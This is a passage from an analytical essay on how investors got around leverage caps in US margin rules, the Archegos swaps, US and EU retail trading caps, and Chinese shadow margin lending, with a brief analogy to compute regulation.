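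Even within one bank, a customer could try to split a loan in two. Suppose the requirement is 50% and she buys $100,000 of shares with a $50,000 loan secured on them. If the bank then lent her another $30,000 without collateral to buy more shares, it would have lent $80,000 against the original $100,000. The regulation prevents this by treating all such loans to one borrower as a single credit. But she could legally end up with the same debts by taking the unsecured $30,000 first and the secured $50,000 afterwards.

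The evidence of migration is more direct for Regulation G. The SEC's *Special Study of Securities Markets* (1963) found "clearance lenders" who accepted margins as low as 10% on listed shares when Regulation T required 70%. An investor with $1,000 could hold up to $10,000 of shares through a clearance lender, but only about $1,430 through a broker. These lenders served traders who wanted to pay for shares with the proceeds of selling them and needed money for the days in between.

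The SEC accepted that unregulated loans in total were a small share of security credit and that many were legitimate, but it worried that such thin margins could lead to more margin calls when prices fell. It thus judged the offset to be small but risky for its size. After the Board adopted Regulation G, clearance lending fell to less than 1% of nonbank lending for share purchases.

The same study described a US bank that lent to a foreign bank, which then lent to the US bank's own customer to buy shares. By 1971 the Board was also concerned that Americans were opening accounts with foreign brokers to avoid Regulation T. The Board could not easily regulate lenders in other countries, so Regulation X forbids American borrowers from taking loans that would break Regulation T or U. A government regulating compute could similarly limit either the foreign data centre that rents out chips or the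 domestic developer that rents them.

In 1998 the Board merged Regulation G into Regulation U, which now covers every lender except brokers. The merger changed little in practice, and the rules still treated banks and other lenders differently in some ways. Nonbank lending on shares was modest by then. It peaked at $12.3 billion in 1997, about 12% of security lending by banks and nonbanks, and fell to $7.2 billion, or about 5%, the next year.

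Investors could still avoid the rules. For example, Regulation U sets no fixed margin for loans secured on shares outside its definition of "margin stock", and foreigners who borrow outside the United States can buy American shares with as much leverage as their lenders allow. Nobody can reconstruct how much lending each extension of the rules redirected, because nonbank lenders registered with the Federal Reserve only once and kept their borrowers' statements of purpose in their own files. The sequence of rules does show that some investors moved to new channels and that regulators found each one only after a delay, which was as long as 34 years for lenders who were neither banks nor brokers.

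A lightly used lending channel can also grow for reasons other than evasion. By March 2000, US offices of foreign banks and similar institutions made more than 60% of all security loans by US banks, up from very little in the early 1970s. The margin requirement had not changed since 1974, so no new tightening could have driven borrowers to them. Fortune suggests other causes, including foreign investors' growing purchases of US securities and international capital rules that favoured low-risk loans.

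### Did margin changes affect volatility?

Between 1934 and 1974, the Federal Reserve changed the margin requirement 21 times, within a range of 40% to 100%. In the late 1980s, economists used these changes to test whether higher requirements made share prices steadier. The answer bears on displacement because a cap that investors can easily avoid should have little effect on the market.

The best-known evidence that margin requirements affect volatility comes from Gikas Hardouvelis, whose studies Fortune reviews. In 1988 he compared volatility over a moving 12-month window with the margin requirement, allowing for influences such as the volatility of industrial production and interest rates. A requirement 10 percentage points higher went with volatility about 6% below its average. In 1990 he used a better monthly measure and found that the same difference in the requirement went with volatility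 about 7 to 10% lower. If monthly volatility averaged 5%, for example, raising the requirement from 50% to 60% would have reduced it to between 4.5% and 4.65%.

His critics raised three main objections:

- Paul Kupiec pointed out that the 1988 sample included the early 1930s, when volatility was extreme and no federal margin requirement existed. He found that the effect disappeared without the years before 1935 and the last quarter of 1987. Hardouvelis had also reported results that began in 1934, and these showed a smaller but still significant effect.
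- A 12-month window shares 11 of its months with the window before it, so successive readings are nearly the same observation. Hsieh and Miller (1990) tried to correct for this by studying changes in volatility instead of its level, and found no effect. Hardouvelis and Theodossiou replied in 2002 that this correction was inappropriate, and that a proper version confirmed the original result.
- The Federal Reserve raised the requirement when share prices were high and lowered it when they were low. Volatility tends to be low in rising markets and high in falling ones, so the two would move in opposite directions even if margin rules had no effect. William Schwert stressed this point in 1989 and found no sign that higher requirements reduced later volatility.

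Kupiec also estimated a model in which the expected return could change along with volatility, using monthly data from 1935 to just before the crash of October 1987. The effect of margin requirements had the sign that Hardouvelis predicted but was not statistically significant. In 1989, Michael Salinger reasoned that a margin requirement should matter only when prices are rising, because it restricts purchases, and that existing margin debt should matter only when prices are falling, because it leads to forced sales. He found no significant effect of either. Although the critics have not shown that the effect is zero, on balance they have the better case on its size, since a result that depends so much on the sample and the measure of volatility is a weak basis for policy.

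Pruitt and Tse (1996), in *The Price, Volatility, Volume, and Liquidity Effects of Changes in Federal Reserve Margin Requirements*, note that Hsieh and Miller found less margin credit when requirements rose. Hsieh and Miller treated this result as expected, but it is the most interesting one for displacement. Margin credit shrank while the market's volatility stayed the same, which is what complete displacement would produce. The same pattern would also appear if nobody replaced the lost loans and margin debt was too small to affect volatility.

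Fortune compared stock market volatility with the amount of margin debt from 1975 to 2001, when the margin requirement never changed. He estimated that if margin debt fell by a fifth, from 1.25% to 1% of the stock market's value, monthly volatility on NASDAQ, where share prices are more volatile, would fall from 6.42% to 6.30% at most. The effect on the S&P 500, an index of large companies, would be negligible. Suppose a higher margin requirement caused that fall in debt. NASDAQ's volatility would be 6.30% if investors replaced none of the lost loans, about 6.36% if they replaced half, and 6.42% if they replaced all of them. These differences are too small for any test on monthly share prices to distinguish reliably between investors replacing all of the loans and replacing none. Fortune also warns that his estimates are correlations, and that volatile markets may themselves attract traders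 who use margin loans.

Effects on lending are no easier to detect, because margin debt is so small compared with home loans and corporate bonds. A market-wide study also has no comparison group, because every investor faced the new requirement on the same day.

### Shares with and without margin loans

Pruitt and Tse built a comparison group from over-the-counter shares, those traded outside the stock exchanges. In the early 1970s, brokers could lend against some of these shares but not others, so a change in the margin requirement should directly affect only the first kind. For each of the four changes between 1970 and 1974, they matched 20 companies whose shares were eligible for margin loans with 20 whose shares were not. They matched by industry and, where they had a choice, by market value and the ratio of debt to equity. They included debt because investors might treat company borrowing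 as a substitute for their own, which is the assumption behind Goldberg's theory.

If the margin requirement had been holding back buyers, margin-eligible shares should have outperformed ineligible ones after a reduction and underperformed them after an increase.

| Change in margin requirement | Return on eligible shares minus return on others, next 25 trading days |
|---|---|
| May 1970: cut by 15 points | +3.3% |
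| December 1971: cut by 10 points | −2.3% |
| November 1972: raised by 10 points | −1.2% |
| January 1974: cut by 15 points | −7.2% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction from the one expected. Pruitt and Tse think it reflects the tendency of small companies' shares to do well in January, since the ineligible companies were smaller. Volatility fell in both groups after three of the four changes, two of which were reductions in the requirement, and the groups never differed significantly. Pruitt and Tse concluded that prices react to margin changes only because investors take the changes as news about the market or the economy.

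That conclusion is too strong, because with 20 companies in each group, the study could easily miss a modest effect. It also assumes that a margin change doesn't affect ineligible shares. If investors who could borrow less against eligible shares switched to riskier ineligible ones, the change would affect both groups, and the difference between them would understate its effect. The model by Brumm and colleagues predicts this kind of spillover, in which regulating one asset mainly affects the volatility of another.

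Stronger restrictions on single shares seem to have had more effect. James Largay studied 109 shares on which the exchanges had imposed special margin restrictions in 1968–69. After the restriction, their prices levelled off or fell and trading declined. But the exchanges had typically chosen shares whose prices were rising sharply, and some of these rises might have ended anyway. Paul Seguin examined about 2,400 over-the-counter shares that became eligible for margin loans between 1976 and 1987 and found that their prices rose by about 2% while their volatility fell. This counts against the idea that margin credit always makes a share more volatile. Neither study followed the investors, so neither shows whether people who lost access to credit for one share moved to another.

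### Margin rules and high-beta shares

Jylhä (2018) used the same 40 years of margin changes but looked for risk shifting instead of volatility. The study compared how steeply returns rose with beta in periods with different margin requirements.

The slope was flatter when the margin requirement was higher, as Black's model predicts if constrained investors turn to high-beta shares. Jylhä's result fits the theory better than Frazzini and Heje Pedersen's test, perhaps because a margin requirement measures borrowing limits more directly than the interest-rate gap they used.

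This is the best market-wide evidence that US margin rules changed which shares investors wanted. Studies of overall volatility could miss such a change, because a shift in demand can alter relative prices without altering the market's total risk. This evidence also calls for caution, because the Federal Reserve tended to raise requirements in booms, when enthusiastic investors may bid up high-beta shares whatever the margin rule. We also can't calculate an offset share from a flatter slope, because the same slope could result from a few constrained investors taking on much riskier shares or from many adjusting slightly. The slope also doesn't measure loans from outside the capped channel.

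### Archegos and total return swaps

By the time Archegos Capital Management collapsed in March 2021, a large investor could get leverage on US shares without taking a margin loan. Archegos managed the personal fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, and built most of its positions through *total return swaps*. In these contracts, a bank pays the investor any gain on a share plus its dividends, and the investor pays the bank any loss plus a financing charge.

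Suppose Archegos signs a swap on $100 million of shares and deposits $10 million with the bank as margin. The bank pays Archegos $5 million if the shares rise by 5%, and Archegos pays the bank $5 million if they fall by 5%. The bank usually buys the shares itself to offset its gains and losses on the swap. Archegos is in almost the same position as if it had borrowed $90 million and bought the shares. But Regulation T's 50% requirement does not apply, because Archegos has neither bought the shares nor taken a loan to buy them. Archegos also did not have to disclose its stake publicly, as a large shareholder would.

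The SEC alleged in 2022 that Archegos's capital had grown from about $1.5 billion to more than $36 billion in a year, and its exposure from $10 billion to $160 billion. On those figures, leverage when exposure peaked was about 4.4:1, more than twice what Regulation T allows at purchase. An inquiry that Credit Suisse commissioned into its losses found that the bank had accepted margin of only 7.5% on many swaps, which allows leverage of about 13:1 on those contracts. The margin was a fixed sum, so it shrank relative to the position as the shares rose. The bank paid out the gains in cash, which Archegos could use as margin for new swaps.

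In late March 2021, ViacomCBS, one of Archegos's largest positions, announced a sale of new shares, and its share price fell sharply. Archegos could not meet its margin calls, and the banks sold the shares they had been holding against the swaps. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, Nomura $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley $0.9 billion and UBS slightly less. Each bank had financed only part of Archegos's positions, and Archegos had misled the banks about the rest. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024.

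The whole $160 billion counts as displacement from Regulation T only if Archegos would otherwise have accepted 2:1 leverage from a broker. Since 2007, US rules have also let brokers offer larger accounts *portfolio margin*, which is based on a model of possible losses and can allow leverage of more than 6:1 on a diversified set of shares. Archegos's holdings were too concentrated for the most generous terms, but it might have obtained some extra leverage this way. Swaps also offered secrecy, which mattered to Archegos because it was trying to move prices. The case therefore shows how much exposure an investor can build up outside the rule, but not how much of that exposure was due to the rule.

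The danger in the new channel is clearer. Clearance lenders in the early 1960s accepted margins of 10% when the rule for brokers was 70%, and Credit Suisse accepted 7.5% when it was 50%. Margins this far below the rule leave a much thinner cushion against losses, so even a modest offset share can do harm.

Regulators responded mainly by pressing banks to manage these risks better. In 2023 the Federal Reserve fined UBS, which had taken over Credit Suisse, $268.5 million for Credit Suisse's failures over Archegos. In December 2021 the SEC proposed requiring investors to disclose large swap positions in individual companies, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The most direct limit on leverage came from an international standard that predates the collapse. Regulators phased it in between 2016 and 2022, starting with the largest users of derivatives. It sets a default margin of 15% on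 equity swaps that do not go through a clearing house, which is twice what Credit Suisse had accepted but still permits leverage of about 6.7:1.

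## Trading accounts before and after leverage caps

Account records show what individual investors do when a leverage limit changes, which share prices and loan totals could not show for the US margin requirement. Some recent caps have also applied to traders in one region while similar traders elsewhere kept their old limits. This lets researchers use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change among people subject to a rule with the change among similar people who are not. If trading falls by 30% among US customers after a cap and by 10% among Europeans in the same months, the estimated effect of the cap is a fall of 20 percentage points. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It also covers only the accounts in the data, so it cannot distinguish a customer who has moved to another broker from one who has stopped trading.

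### The US currency cap of 2010

Heimer and Simsek (2017), in *Should retail investors' leverage be limited?*, studied the CFTC's October 2010 cap, which limited leverage to 50:1 on major currency pairs and 20:1 on others. They used records from a social network for currency traders, which copied every trade from its members' accounts at about 45 brokers. From May 2010 to April 2011, they compared 1,193 US traders with 1,479 Europeans, whose brokers could still offer more than 50:1. The groups were similar in age, experience and trading style, and their daily trading volumes tended to rise and fall together before the cap.

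The cap reduced US traders' monthly volume by about 23% relative to the Europeans'. Most of the drop came from smaller positions. The number of trades fell by only about 10%, and that estimate was no longer statistically significant once Heimer and Simsek allowed for differences between brokers. US traders had used more than 50:1 on only about 16% of their trades before the cap, so the average includes many people the cap hardly affected. Among traders with above-median leverage, volume fell by about 30% relative to the rest.

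To study losses, they sorted traders each month into five groups by the leverage each had used the month before.

| Average monthly return | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| US, highest-leverage fifth | −44% | −20% |
| US, lowest-leverage fifth | −3% | −2% |
| Europe, highest-leverage fifth | −34% | −29% |
| Europe, lowest-leverage fifth | −2% | −2% |

In the US, the gap between the highest and lowest groups narrowed by 24 percentage points, while in Europe it narrowed by 6. The claim that the cap cut high-leverage traders' losses by 40% is based on the difference of 18 points a month, which is about 40% of the 44% that the highest US group had been losing. The figure needs care because the groups were re-sorted every month. The top fifth after the cap may have been different people from the top fifth before it, and anyone who had left for another broker was no longer in any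 group.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from lower trading costs. The brokers charged nothing extra for leverage but earned a spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices, on the whole position. Suppose the spread is 0.03%. A trader with $1,000 who uses 100:1 leverage holds $100,000 of currency and pays $30, or 3% of her money, per trade. At 50:1 she pays $15. These traders made six or seven trades a day on the days they traded, so these costs added up quickly. Heimer and Simsek had no direct data on spreads, but they estimated that even a spread of 0.02% would explain about 60% of the high-leverage group's losses. The cap therefore helped people mainly by making them trade less, and a trader who rebuilt her old positions elsewhere at a similar spread would have kept losing money.

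They report no test of whether traders moved to foreign brokers. They argue that moving would have been difficult, because brokers check each customer's nationality or residence against official documents and a domestic bank account. This is a reason to expect that few traders moved, but it doesn't apply to switching to other products such as options.

Heimer and Simsek's closest evidence on whether traders moved offshore is an analysis of who joined or left the market. After the cap, the number of US traders who stopped trading fell by roughly 8.5% relative to Europe, although the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. If many existing customers had closed their accounts and gone offshore, that number should have risen. But a trader could have kept a US account and opened a second one abroad, which would appear in the data only as lower US volume. The number of newcomers fell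 by about 10%. Some of them may have started with a foreign broker instead, and others may never have traded currencies. Heimer and Simsek advise caution about these results because they had to infer entry and exit from activity on a social network.

The effect on volume also shrank after February 2011, from large to relatively small. Traders might have rebuilt their positions inside the same accounts, for instance by depositing more money. However, the median trader appears in the data for only four months, so the later estimates come partly from different people.

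The estimated effect of the cap could be too small or too large. At least one large broker ignored the cap for several months and later paid heavy fines, so some traders counted as capped were not, which would make the cap look weaker than it was. The same rules required brokers with US customers to register with the CFTC, and any effect of registration on trading would be counted as an effect of the cap.

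To calculate an offset share in volatility, we would need to know how risky the traders' accounts were before and after the cap. Heimer and Simsek mention only that unpublished tests gave mixed evidence, which seemed to point towards lower volatility. They found that US currency brokers' spare capital fell by about 25% relative to other brokers. Of roughly 25 currency brokers at the time of the cap, four were left when Heimer and Simsek wrote. US brokers would have lost revenue whether their customers stopped trading or went abroad, so we can't infer from the industry's decline how much trading disappeared.

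### The European cap of 2018

Pelster measured the riskiness of the assets that traders chose, which the US study did not. His data come from a broker that sold contracts for difference (CFDs), which pay the customer the change in an asset's price without her having to own the asset. The broker had offered 2:1, 5:1 or 10:1 leverage on individual shares at the same trading cost. From 1 August 2018, ESMA's cap removed the 10:1 option for retail customers in the European Union, while customers elsewhere kept it. The study covers about 2.1 million trades made between March and December 2018 by 49,696 investors, 28,694 of whom were subject to the cap.

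Average leverage among the EU investors fell from 6.6 to 4.7. It fell on the day the cap took effect, not after the announcement in March. Leverage barely changed among investors elsewhere. At the same time, the EU investors moved into shares that were about 7% more volatile than those they would otherwise have chosen.

This is risk shifting, and its pattern fits the portfolio model. EU investors who had previously used 10:1 leverage shifted more towards volatile shares than those who never had. Investors who had traded the least volatile shares did not shift, while those already in volatile shares shifted most. The effect was about three times the average among investors under 25 and absent among those over 65. Pelster found that inexperienced investors did not shift more than experienced ones, which suggests that many of the investors who shifted wanted the risk and knew how to get it.

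Some also turned to cryptocurrencies, whose share of trades rose by 1.8 percentage points from an average of about 10%. ESMA had capped leverage on cryptocurrencies at 2:1, but this made little difference because investors had used hardly any leverage on them. They didn't need it to take large risks, since even the least volatile cryptocurrency on the platform was more volatile than 95% of the shares.

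### How much of the risk came back

Pelster does not calculate an offset share, but the averages allow a rough estimate. By the identity that position volatility equals asset volatility times leverage, the position volatility after the cap, as a fraction of what it was before, is

4.7/6.6 × 1.07 = 0.76

Risk in the average share position therefore fell by about 24%, compared with the 29% it would have fallen if investors had kept the same shares. The move to more volatile shares restored 5 of those 29 percentage points, an offset share of about one sixth.

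This estimate is based on averages, so it could be wrong if, for example, the investors who cut their leverage most also changed their shares most. A separate estimate in the paper gives it some support. Pelster multiplied leverage by volatility for each trade and found that the product fell by 0.183. The paper gives no starting value, but the average share in the data had a volatility of 0.11, and 6.6 × 0.11 is about 0.73. A fall of 0.183 from 0.73 is 25%, close to the 24% above. The paper's conclusion describes overall risk-taking as "slightly lower", which understates a fall of about a quarter.

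The offset share depends on the measure of volatility. The 7% figure uses a measure that changes with market conditions. On a measure fixed before the study began, the stocks were 5 to 6% more volatile, and the offset share is about 14%. On a measure of company-specific risk, the stocks were about 2.5% more volatile, and the offset share is 6%. These estimates all leave out cryptocurrencies, so the true offset on this platform was probably somewhat higher.

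The paper's explanation of why investors did not restore more of their risk also contains a mistake, or at least an unexplained number. Pelster writes that they would have needed shares 2.9 times as risky as before, and that even moving from the calmer quarter of shares (volatility 0.07) to the more volatile quarter (0.13) would not have been enough. But by the paper's own identity, investors needed shares only 6.6/4.7 = 1.4 times as volatile to offset a fall in leverage from 6.6 to 4.7. The figure of 2.9 may come from adding 1 to the fall in leverage (1.87), although Pelster doesn't say so.

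The correction changes the explanation, because shares volatile enough to fully restore investors' earlier risk were on the platform and most investors chose not to buy them. Moving from a volatility of 0.07 to 0.13 multiplies it by nearly 1.9, more than the average investor needed, and even moving up from the median share, at 0.09, would have been enough. The portfolio model predicts this restraint for people who bear their own losses. An investor who had used 10:1 on every trade would have needed to double her volatility, so a shortage of volatile shares may still explain some of the restraint among the heaviest users of leverage.

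Investors held riskier shares after the cap and did not offset the extra risk by diversifying. They held fewer than three different shares on a typical day, and their accounts became slightly more concentrated. Even so, the volatility of the whole account, including leverage, fell. The average return per trade improved by about 1.2 percentage points, and losses of more than 60% became much less common.

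The cap also seems to have affected investors it did not bind. The platform lets customers copy one another's trades, and investors outside the EU who had copied an EU investor also moved towards more volatile shares, by about a quarter as much as the EU investors themselves. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests an unwanted effect that the usual three forms of displacement leave out. These investors copied others who were responding to the cap, without taking over anyone's business or getting round a rule themselves.

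### What one broker's records leave out

Pelster included only investors who traded at this broker both before and after the cap. This stops new customers with different tastes from distorting the comparison, but it also excludes anyone who reacted to the cap by leaving at once.

Even a few departures could raise the offset share substantially. Suppose 100 investors start with equal positions. Ninety stay and cut their risk by 24%, while the other ten move to a foreign broker and keep all their risk. Total risk then falls by about 22%, and the offset share rises from a sixth to about a quarter. If the ten who left had used the most leverage, which seems likely, the share would be higher still.

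The records also show each position as a percentage of the customer's deposit, not as a sum of money. A customer who responded to the cap by doubling her deposit and halving her leverage would appear to have halved her risk, even though her exposure in euros was unchanged. Her leverage would really have fallen if the new money came from her savings, but not if it came from a personal loan.

### Foreign brokers and professional clients

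Pelster found posts on trading forums, mostly from late June 2018, in which people looked for foreign brokers that did not have to follow the new rule. The posts show that some people were interested in moving, but not how many moved.

In July 2019 ESMA publicly warned CFD providers that were encouraging retail customers to apply for professional status or offering to move their accounts to a company in the same group outside the EU. Customers whose accounts moved could keep the same brand and much the same trading screen, so the broker took on most of the effort that normally keeps small investors from moving.

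Professional status didn't even require a change of country, because ESMA's cap protected only retail clients. Under EU law, a broker can treat an individual as professional if she asks for it, the broker judges her competent, and she meets two of three tests:

- she has made an average of ten sizeable trades per quarter over the past year;
- she has a portfolio of financial instruments and cash worth more than €500,000;
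- she has worked in a relevant financial job for at least a year.

The tests are meant to pick out people who understand the risks or can afford the losses. The wealth test does this reasonably well. The trading test is weaker, because someone who trades too much and steadily loses money will pass it. The highest-leverage traders in Heimer and Simsek's data lost 44% of their money a month, and such traders could easily make ten trades a quarter.

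How much more dangerous a reclassified position is than a capped one also varies from case to case. ESMA's rules guaranteed that retail clients could not lose more than they had deposited, but professional clients have no such guarantee unless their broker chooses to offer one. This may not matter much to a wealthy and experienced trader, but for someone who was talked into applying for professional status, the cap has led to higher leverage and less protection than she would have had as a retail client.

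Neither the warning nor the rules contain the figures needed to calculate an offset share. That would require tracking the same customers across categories and companies, including companies abroad that do not report to European regulators. The warning shows that the brokers themselves helped move customers, which a study of investors' preferences would miss.

Some of these routes close over time. Australia was outside the European rule, and its residents were part of Pelster's comparison group. In March 2021 the Australian regulator introduced its own leverage caps on retail CFDs, also with a maximum of 30:1. A European who had moved to an Australian broker for higher leverage would then have had to move again to keep it. Fewer people will move a second time, but those who do will probably end up in a country with weaker supervision.

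### The GameStop restrictions

In January 2021 Robinhood and some other US brokers restricted trading because customers were rushing to buy shares in GameStop, a video-game retailer, and in other companies that had become popular on social media. The brokers stopped customers from buying more of these shares, or limited how many each customer could hold, but still let them sell. Researchers who studied such restrictions on 38 stocks found that traders turned to options.

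An option is a right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. It costs much less than the share, so a small sum gives exposure to a large position. If the restriction led an investor to buy options instead of paying in full for GameStop shares, she could have ended up with more leverage than she had planned.

However, the brokers limited positions, not leverage, so they stopped customers with plenty of cash as well as those who wanted to borrow. A leverage cap restricts only borrowing. The restrictions also ended within days, and buying an option is much faster than opening and funding an account at another broker, so the episode probably overstates how much traders would turn to options under a cap that lasts for years. These companies were also in the news all week, which makes it hard to know how much options trading there would have been without the restrictions.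 The finding is good evidence that some retail traders will switch products when a broker blocks the one they want, but we can't use it to estimate the offset share of a leverage cap.

### Leveraged funds and options as substitutes for margin

Leveraged funds are the simplest replacement for a margin loan. A fund that promises twice the daily return of a share or index does its own borrowing, usually through derivatives. An investor who puts in $1,000 gets $2,000 of exposure, the same as with 2:1 margin. She can buy the fund in an ordinary account without signing a loan agreement.

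The risks differ slightly. She cannot lose more than she paid, and she won't face margin calls. But the fund resets its leverage every day, which costs her money when prices go up and down. Suppose an index rises from 100 to 110 one day and falls back to 100 the next. A fund that doubles the index's daily return gains 20% and then loses 18.2%, so it ends nearly 2% down.

Options allow far more leverage than this. Suppose a share trades at $100 and an option to buy it at $100 within a week costs $2. With $1,000 she can buy options on 500 shares. If the share ends the week at $104, the options are worth $2,000, double what she paid. With the same $1,000 and 2:1 margin, she would have held 20 shares and gained $80. If the share ends the week at $100 or below, she loses the whole $1,000 on the options, whereas with margin she would have lost only twice the percentage fall in the share price.

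The broker in Pelster's study sold neither leveraged funds nor options, so EU investors who used either to replace their lost leverage would have had to buy them elsewhere. The paper cites several relevant studies of funds. Hitzemann and colleagues found in 2022 that mutual funds with high betas attracted more money when limits on borrowing tightened, and that such funds charged higher fees. Jylhä and Rintamäki studied funds that lost a source of borrowing when one part of the US credit market collapsed in February 2008. These funds then bought high-beta shares and sold low-beta ones. Their professional managers, who had not chosen to give up leverage, responded in the same way as the retail traders Pelster studied.

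Frazzini and Heje Pedersen found in later work that investors pay for leverage built into a product. Demand for options and leveraged funds raises their prices and lowers their returns relative to their risk. In the migration condition, this is part of the added cost of the uncapped channel. The cost should discourage some investors from using that channel, but not those who don't notice it.

In Europe, ESMA's cap on CFDs did not cover a similar product, turbo certificates. Banks issue these certificates, which give leveraged exposure to a share or index and expire if the price hits a set barrier. The Dutch regulator limited leverage on turbos in October 2021. In 2025 the German regulator, BaFin, reported that about three quarters of retail investors in turbos had lost money between 2019 and 2023. CFD customers had lost money at similar rates, which was why ESMA had intervened. An investor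 who switched from CFDs to turbos was therefore probably no safer, but we cannot tell from BaFin's figure how many turbo investors had switched from CFDs or had been constrained by the cap.

Recent US data are also inconclusive. By 2025, options that expired on the day of the trade made up more than half of S&P 500 options trading, according to Cboe, the exchange that lists them. Margin debt passed $1 trillion in mid-2025, though we might expect it to have shrunk if these options had mainly replaced margin loans. Rising share prices and a general appetite for risk could have driven both kinds of growth. There was also no new US margin cap to push people from margin loans to options.

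Options still matter to caps. Some people who buy them might borrow more if the margin rule allowed it, and the public already knows how to trade options. We should therefore expect a much tighter margin rule to produce a higher offset share today than it would have in the 1970s, but nobody has tested this.

### Regulated and shadow margin accounts in China

The studies so far have data from only one side of the boundary, so their conclusions about the other side are guesses. *The Drivers and Implications of Retail Margin Trading* (Bian, Da and colleagues, 2025) uses account records from both sides. The records cover May to July 2015, when Chinese share prices rose steeply until mid-June and then crashed.

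Chinese investors could borrow from their broker or from a shadow lender. Rules capped the leverage on broker loans and required borrowers to have enough money and experience. Shadow lenders, who often lent through online platforms, usually did not ask about money or experience, and they agreed on a maximum leverage with their customers.

| | Broker margin accounts | Shadow margin accounts |
|---|---|---|
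| Average leverage | 1.4:1 | 6.4:1 |
| Annual interest | about 8% | often over 25% |
| Maximum leverage | set by the regulator | agreed with the lender |
| Fall in share prices that wipes out the average investor | 71% | 16% |

The last row is calculated as one divided by the leverage, ignoring interest. The Chinese market lost nearly 30% of its value between mid-June and the end of July. In a fall of that size, an investor at 1.4:1 would have lost about 42% of her money, while one at 6.4:1 would have lost all of it about halfway through, unless she or her lender sold first.

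An investor with leverage of 6.4:1 has borrowed 5.4 times her own money, so at 25% annual interest she owes 135% of her own money a year. Her shares have to rise by about 21% a year just to cover the interest. Many investors probably planned to borrow for only a few weeks, which makes the cost more understandable, but they were still paying a rate at least 17 percentage points higher than a broker would have charged. The investor in the earlier theoretical example, who weighed risk and return sensibly, would have paid at most 2 points extra. Bian and colleagues think investors accepted these rates because they wanted lottery-like gains, partly out of overconfidence. They found that margin investors did no better than the market.

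The investors who borrowed from brokers were different from those who borrowed from shadow lenders, so the difference between 1.4 and 6.4 does not isolate the effect of regulation. Brokers lent only to investors with some wealth and experience, and on average these investors used very little of the leverage on offer. People who wanted a lot of leverage had a reason to go to a shadow lender from the start.

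### The 500,000-renminbi test

One eligibility rule allows a cleaner comparison. Brokers could lend only to investors with more than 500,000 renminbi in their accounts. An investor with 510,000 is much like one with 490,000, except that only the first can borrow. If the two groups behave differently, access to margin is the likely reason.

Bian and colleagues measured how many lottery-like shares each group held. Chinese exchanges limit a share's daily rise to 10%, so the researchers defined lottery-like shares by how many days in a row they had hit that limit in the past year. Three such days in a row raise the price by 33%, enough to pay a year's interest even to a shadow lender.

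Investors just above the line, who could borrow, held more lottery-like shares than those just below it. The simple portfolio model predicts the opposite. In this case leverage and risky assets went together, and a rule that denied people margin loans would have reduced both.

This appears to contradict Pelster, who found that investors bought riskier shares when they lost leverage. Borrowing costs may explain the difference. Chinese margin investors had to earn back their interest, and a share that might gain 33% in three days was one way to do it, whereas Pelster's investors paid the same trading cost at any leverage. The results may also differ because the studies measured different things. Pelster's strongest results are for volatility. He also looked at lottery-like shares, but he defined them differently, and their increase in his main comparison was not statistically significant.

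The Chinese data also provide some support for substitution. Margin investors held shares with *lower* betas than other investors did, as we would expect if they had borrowed to get more market risk instead of buying high-beta shares. This evidence is weaker than the test at the 500,000 line because it only compares two groups who chose for themselves whether to borrow. On balance, a cap on margin loans could push investors towards high-beta shares while making them less interested in lottery-like shares. How much total risk shifts would then depend on which kind of risk the investors wanted.

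The test cannot measure how many people the rule sent to shadow lenders, because it compares customers of regulated brokers with one another. It would not count an investor with 490,000 renminbi who was refused a loan and went to a shadow lender as having moved. The data also cover only three months, with no period before the rules existed and no date on which they changed. Shadow lending grew quickly in early 2015, but so did broker lending, and a booming market encouraged both. To estimate an offset share, we would need to know how many shadow borrowers would have used a broker if the rules had let them, and on what terms. Some would gladly have taken a broker's loan at 8%, but others wanted more leverage than any cautious lender would have given them, even without a rule.

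### Selling before the limit

The same records are much better evidence about the danger of the unregulated channel. If an account's leverage reached its maximum, the lender could take over the account and sell its shares. Bian and colleagues measured how far each account was from that maximum in typical daily moves of its shares. Shadow accounts that a single typical daily fall could push over the limit sold 23% more of their holdings that day than accounts with no borrowing.

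Investors did most of this selling themselves, before the lender could take over their accounts, to avoid reaching the limit. To test whether the limit itself contributed, beyond the losses that had brought investors near it, the researchers compared shadow accounts with the same leverage and returns but different maximums. Investors with lower maximums sold more. Lenders might have given lower maximums to nervous customers, so the researchers also used the average maximum on accounts opened around the same time, which one customer's temperament could hardly affect. The result was almost the same.

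As these investors approached the limit in a falling market, they tended to keep their lottery-like shares and sell the others. The shares they sold fell in price and then recovered over the following weeks, which suggests that the sales, rather than a decline in the companies' worth, had pushed the price down. Losses on one share could therefore spread to an unrelated one because the same indebted people owned both.

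People who had never borrowed but held the same shares also lost money, so a regulator who counts only the borrowers' losses will underestimate the harm of each displaced loan. If a displaced loan does five times the harm of a broker's loan, a cap does more harm than good once more than a fifth of the lending has moved. The Chinese data make it plausible that displaced loans do much more harm than brokers' loans, but they don't show how much more or what share of the lending moved.

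## Bank and mortgage limits

Bank regulators can often measure how much lending moves outside a rule because they collect data from the banks subject to it and from some of their competitors. The best estimates of the offset share come from two papers that use such data from the United Kingdom.

A capital requirement limits a bank's leverage by setting the minimum share of assets that the bank must fund with equity. A requirement of 8% limits leverage to 12.5:1, and a requirement of 10% limits it to 10:1. Regulators usually adjust for risk, so a loan with a risk weight of 50% needs only half as much equity as one with a weight of 100%. A loan-to-value limit caps a home buyer's leverage in the same way. If she can borrow at most 80% of the price, she has to pay the other 20% herself, so her leverage is at most 5:1. At a limit of 90%, it is at most 10:1.

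### UK banks and their unregulated neighbours

Between 1998 and 2007, most countries required every bank to hold capital equal to at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, but the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate minimum for each bank. These minimums ranged from 8% to 23% and averaged 10.8%. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) used 132 changes in them to study how lenders responded, both those subject to the minimums and those exempt from them.

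The rule covered 104 banks. Some were UK-owned, and the rest were foreign banks' subsidiaries, which are separate companies under UK law. The rule did not cover 173 branches of foreign banks. A branch is legally part of the foreign bank and follows the capital rules of that bank's home country. Branches competed with regulated banks across much of the economy, and in four sectors they made at least 40% of the loans.

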